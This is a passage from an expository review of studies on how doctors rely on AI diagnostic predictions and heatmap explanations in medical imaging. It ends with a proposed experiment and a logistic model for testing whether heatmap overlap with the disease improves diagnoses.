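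The neurosurgeons made more errors by keeping their own wrong answers than by over-relying on the AI, although over-reliance gets most of the attention in discussions of medical AI. They initially gave wrong answers in 94 decisions where the AI was right, and in 58 of these (62%) they kept the wrong answer after seeing the prediction. They abandoned a right answer to follow a wrong prediction in only eight decisions.

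Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, also found, in a larger experiment, that rejecting correct AI advice harmed performance more than following wrong advice. Their 125 participants looked for bleeding on 50 CT scans of the head. Each person read every scan in three sessions, once without AI, once with the prediction alone and once with a prediction and annotations on the scan. Annotations made doctors less likely to reject correct advice and improved their performance, especially on difficult scans with bleeding.

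Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, gives figures from what appears to be the published version of this trial, in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The participants were 50 radiologists and 75 less specialised readers, and the AI was right in 80% of cases. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.84 (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). For a reader who is right 80% of the time, that would raise accuracy to about 88%.

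But the figure of 1.84 compares annotated advice with no AI, so it includes the effect of the prediction, as the 6.0 points did in the glioma experiment. It also covers only cases in which the AI was right. The better evidence for the annotations is Gaube and colleagues' finding that doctors rejected correct advice less often when it was annotated. A hospital would also need to know how much the annotations increased over-reliance in the 20% of cases in which the AI was wrong, since an explanation that makes doctors trust the AI more could lead them to accept more of both its correct and incorrect advice. Yesil reports that annotated advice saved 1.8 seconds per scan compared with unaided reading, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.071).

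*Calibrating Reliance*, a study of simulated diagnosis with more than 300 medical professionals, suggests that the problem extends beyond brain scans. Its six tasks included knee MRI, spinal X-rays and heart recordings. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. The advice raised average accuracy by only 2 percentage points, and failing to use good advice was more common and more harmful than following bad advice.

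How much each error matters depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the glioma experiment, the AI was right in 670 decisions and wrong in 89, so there were far more opportunities to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice. A less accurate AI could reverse this balance.

### Why the results differ

The effect of an explanation depends partly on the reader's expertise. HospiMedica International's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) describes an experiment on skin disease by Xu and others, published in *Nature Medicine*. People without medical training judged whether moles were cancerous, and every kind of explanation improved their accuracy, largely because they deferred to the AI. Clinicians listed possible diagnoses for skin conditions and did best when they saw only the AI's prediction. The two groups had different tasks, so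 expertise may not account for all of the difference. Experience may matter less among specialists, since *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) found practically no correlation (−0.08) between dermatologists' experience and how much an explanation helped them.

The AI's error rate also affects what an experiment can measure. Kayser and colleagues cite an earlier experiment led by Gaube in which visual explanations helped physicians who weren't specialists in reading X-rays. It involved 223 physicians and eight chest X-rays, and all the advice was correct. Such an experiment can show that an explanation helps people accept good advice, but it can't detect over-reliance because it includes no wrong advice for them to accept.

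In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) used an AI that had performed well on its laboratory test set but was right about only 12 of 21 more clinically relevant bone X-ray examinations. Fifty-four student radiographers and 40 qualified ones each read three examinations, seeing a heatmap first and then the AI's diagnosis. The feedback improved accuracy overall, but not when the AI was wrong, and not for students reading abnormal films. Because the heatmap always came first, the results can't show what it adds for readers who already know the AI's diagnosis.

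Rainey and colleagues' AI made errors of many kinds. A deliberately biased model would allow a more specific test of whether heatmaps protect doctors from AI errors. For example, researchers could train a pneumothorax classifier to rely on chest drains, confirm that its heatmaps mark the drains, and randomly assign doctors to see its predictions with or without the heatmaps. If the heatmaps work, doctors who see them should reject more of the false alarms on films with a drain and no pneumothorax, without also rejecting more of the correct predictions.

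Researchers also use the word "explanation" for different things. The AI explanations in the two melanoma papers were designed to resemble a dermatologist's reasoning, which addresses the neurosurgeons' complaint about unlabelled bright patches. In the 2024 experiment, 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with the explanations than with the predictions alone (p = 0.013), but the improvement in the 2023 experiment was not significant. The two results are compatible if the true effect is small. If the dermatologists in the 2024 experiment always used the unexplained AI first, practice could also account for some of their improvement.

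Researchers can also imitate an explanation by having an expert draw a box around the disease and presenting this reference annotation as the output of an AI. This lets them control exactly what doctors see. If the box improves diagnosis, that shows that knowing where the disease is helps doctors, but not that Grad-CAM would, since real heatmaps often miss the disease or spread far beyond it. Annotations that mark a bleed on a CT scan are similarly closer to the output of a localisation model than to a map of what a classifier used.

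Finally, results depend on when the explanation appears. According to HospiMedica International, people in the skin disease experiment relied more on the AI when they saw explanations before forming their own opinion. Asking doctors to answer first may therefore reduce over-reliance, but it may also make them more likely to keep a wrong first answer, which was the more damaging mistake for the neurosurgeons.

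### Does more overlap lead to better decisions?

These studies compare an explanation with no explanation, or one kind with another, so they don't test whether heatmaps with higher overlap scores lead to better diagnoses. The glioma researchers published results for each scan, which allows a rough check using ratings instead of overlap scores. After seeing the heatmaps, the neurosurgeons improved most on three scans, with a net gain of two correct answers on each. The heatmaps for those scans had average ratings of 3.90, 5.07 and 6.90 out of 10, so there is no sign that better-rated heatmaps helped more. But only 13 answers changed in the whole experiment, so a real relationship could easily go unnoticed.

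Kayser and colleagues come closer to an answer because they had radiologists rate how correct each heatmap was and had participants judge the films. Participants made better decisions with higher-rated heatmaps when the AI was right, but worse decisions when it was wrong. If overlap with the annotated pathology follows the same pattern, a single correlation between overlap and accuracy would combine the benefit when the AI is right with the harm when it is wrong.

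That is still indirect evidence about overlap. A radiologist can rate a map highly even if its IoU is low, for example when it marks the centre of a large lesion. The researchers also did not vary heatmap quality for the same film. Films with good heatmaps may have had clearer disease, which would make them easier to diagnose with any assistance. The statistical model allowed for some films being harder than others, but only an experiment can fully separate the effect of heatmap quality from the effect of film difficulty.

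Such an experiment would keep the film and the prediction the same and change only the heatmap:

1. Select films with an independent diagnosis and outlined disease, including some on which the AI gives a wrong diagnosis.
2. Make three versions of the heatmap for each film. One covers the outlined disease, one covers part of it and one misses it. Move the same highlighted shape each time, as Qiu did with boxes, so that size and brightness don't change.
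3. Add a fourth version with the prediction and no heatmap.
4. Randomly assign each doctor one version of each film, and rotate the versions so that every film appears equally often in each.
5. Record the doctor's answer before and after the AI's output, along with the time taken and the doctor's confidence.

When the AI wrongly reports disease on a healthy chest film, there is no disease for its heatmap to overlap. The useful errors for this experiment are those in which the AI finds real disease but misnames it, such as calling a collapsed part of the lung pneumonia, because the heatmap can then have high overlap and still support a wrong diagnosis. For false alarms on healthy films, researchers could instead compare a map that marks something resembling disease with one that marks ordinary tissue, and report those results separately.

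The analysis should estimate the effect of overlap separately for right and wrong predictions:

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}}=\beta_0+\beta_1 O_{ij}+\beta_2 C_j+\beta_3 O_{ij}C_j+u_i+v_j$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that doctor $i$ diagnoses film $j$ correctly, $O_{ij}$ is the overlap of the heatmap doctor $i$ sees for film $j$, and $C_j$ is 1 if the AI's prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The terms $u_i$ and $v_j$ account for differences in doctors' skill and films' difficulty. The effect of overlap is $\beta_1$ when the AI is wrong and $\beta_1+\beta_3$ when it is right. If high overlap makes doctors more likely to accept any prediction, $\beta_1$ will be negative and $\beta_1+\beta_3$ will be positive.

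The overall effect then depends on the AI's accuracy. Suppose that replacing low-overlap maps with high-overlap ones raises doctors' accuracy by $g$ points when the AI is right and lowers it by $h$ points when it is wrong. If the AI is right in a share $q$ of cases, the net change is

$$\Delta=qg-(1-q)h$$

With $g=3$ and $h=8$, an AI that is right 90% of the time gives a gain of 2.7 − 0.8 = 1.9 points. An AI that is right 70% of the time gives 2.1 − 2.4 = −0.3 points. So the same improvement in overlap would help at one hospital and do slight harm at another where the AI was less accurate.

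Researchers would need about 4,700 independent answers in each condition to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 85% versus 87% accuracy. Comparing each doctor's answers before and after the AI's output could reduce that number, since most answers don't change. Researchers could also leave out cases that nearly everyone gets right, because a heatmap can barely improve accuracy on them.

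Moving a heatmap by hand shows whether doctors respond to the position of the highlight, but the moved map no longer explains the model. Doctors who see many absurd maps may also start to ignore every map. Researchers should therefore repeat the experiment with unaltered maps from two methods applied to the same model. The two methods should pass the same faithfulness tests but differ clearly in overlap. If the method with higher overlap also led to better diagnoses on new films, developers would have a reason to use overlap when choosing a heatmap for doctors.
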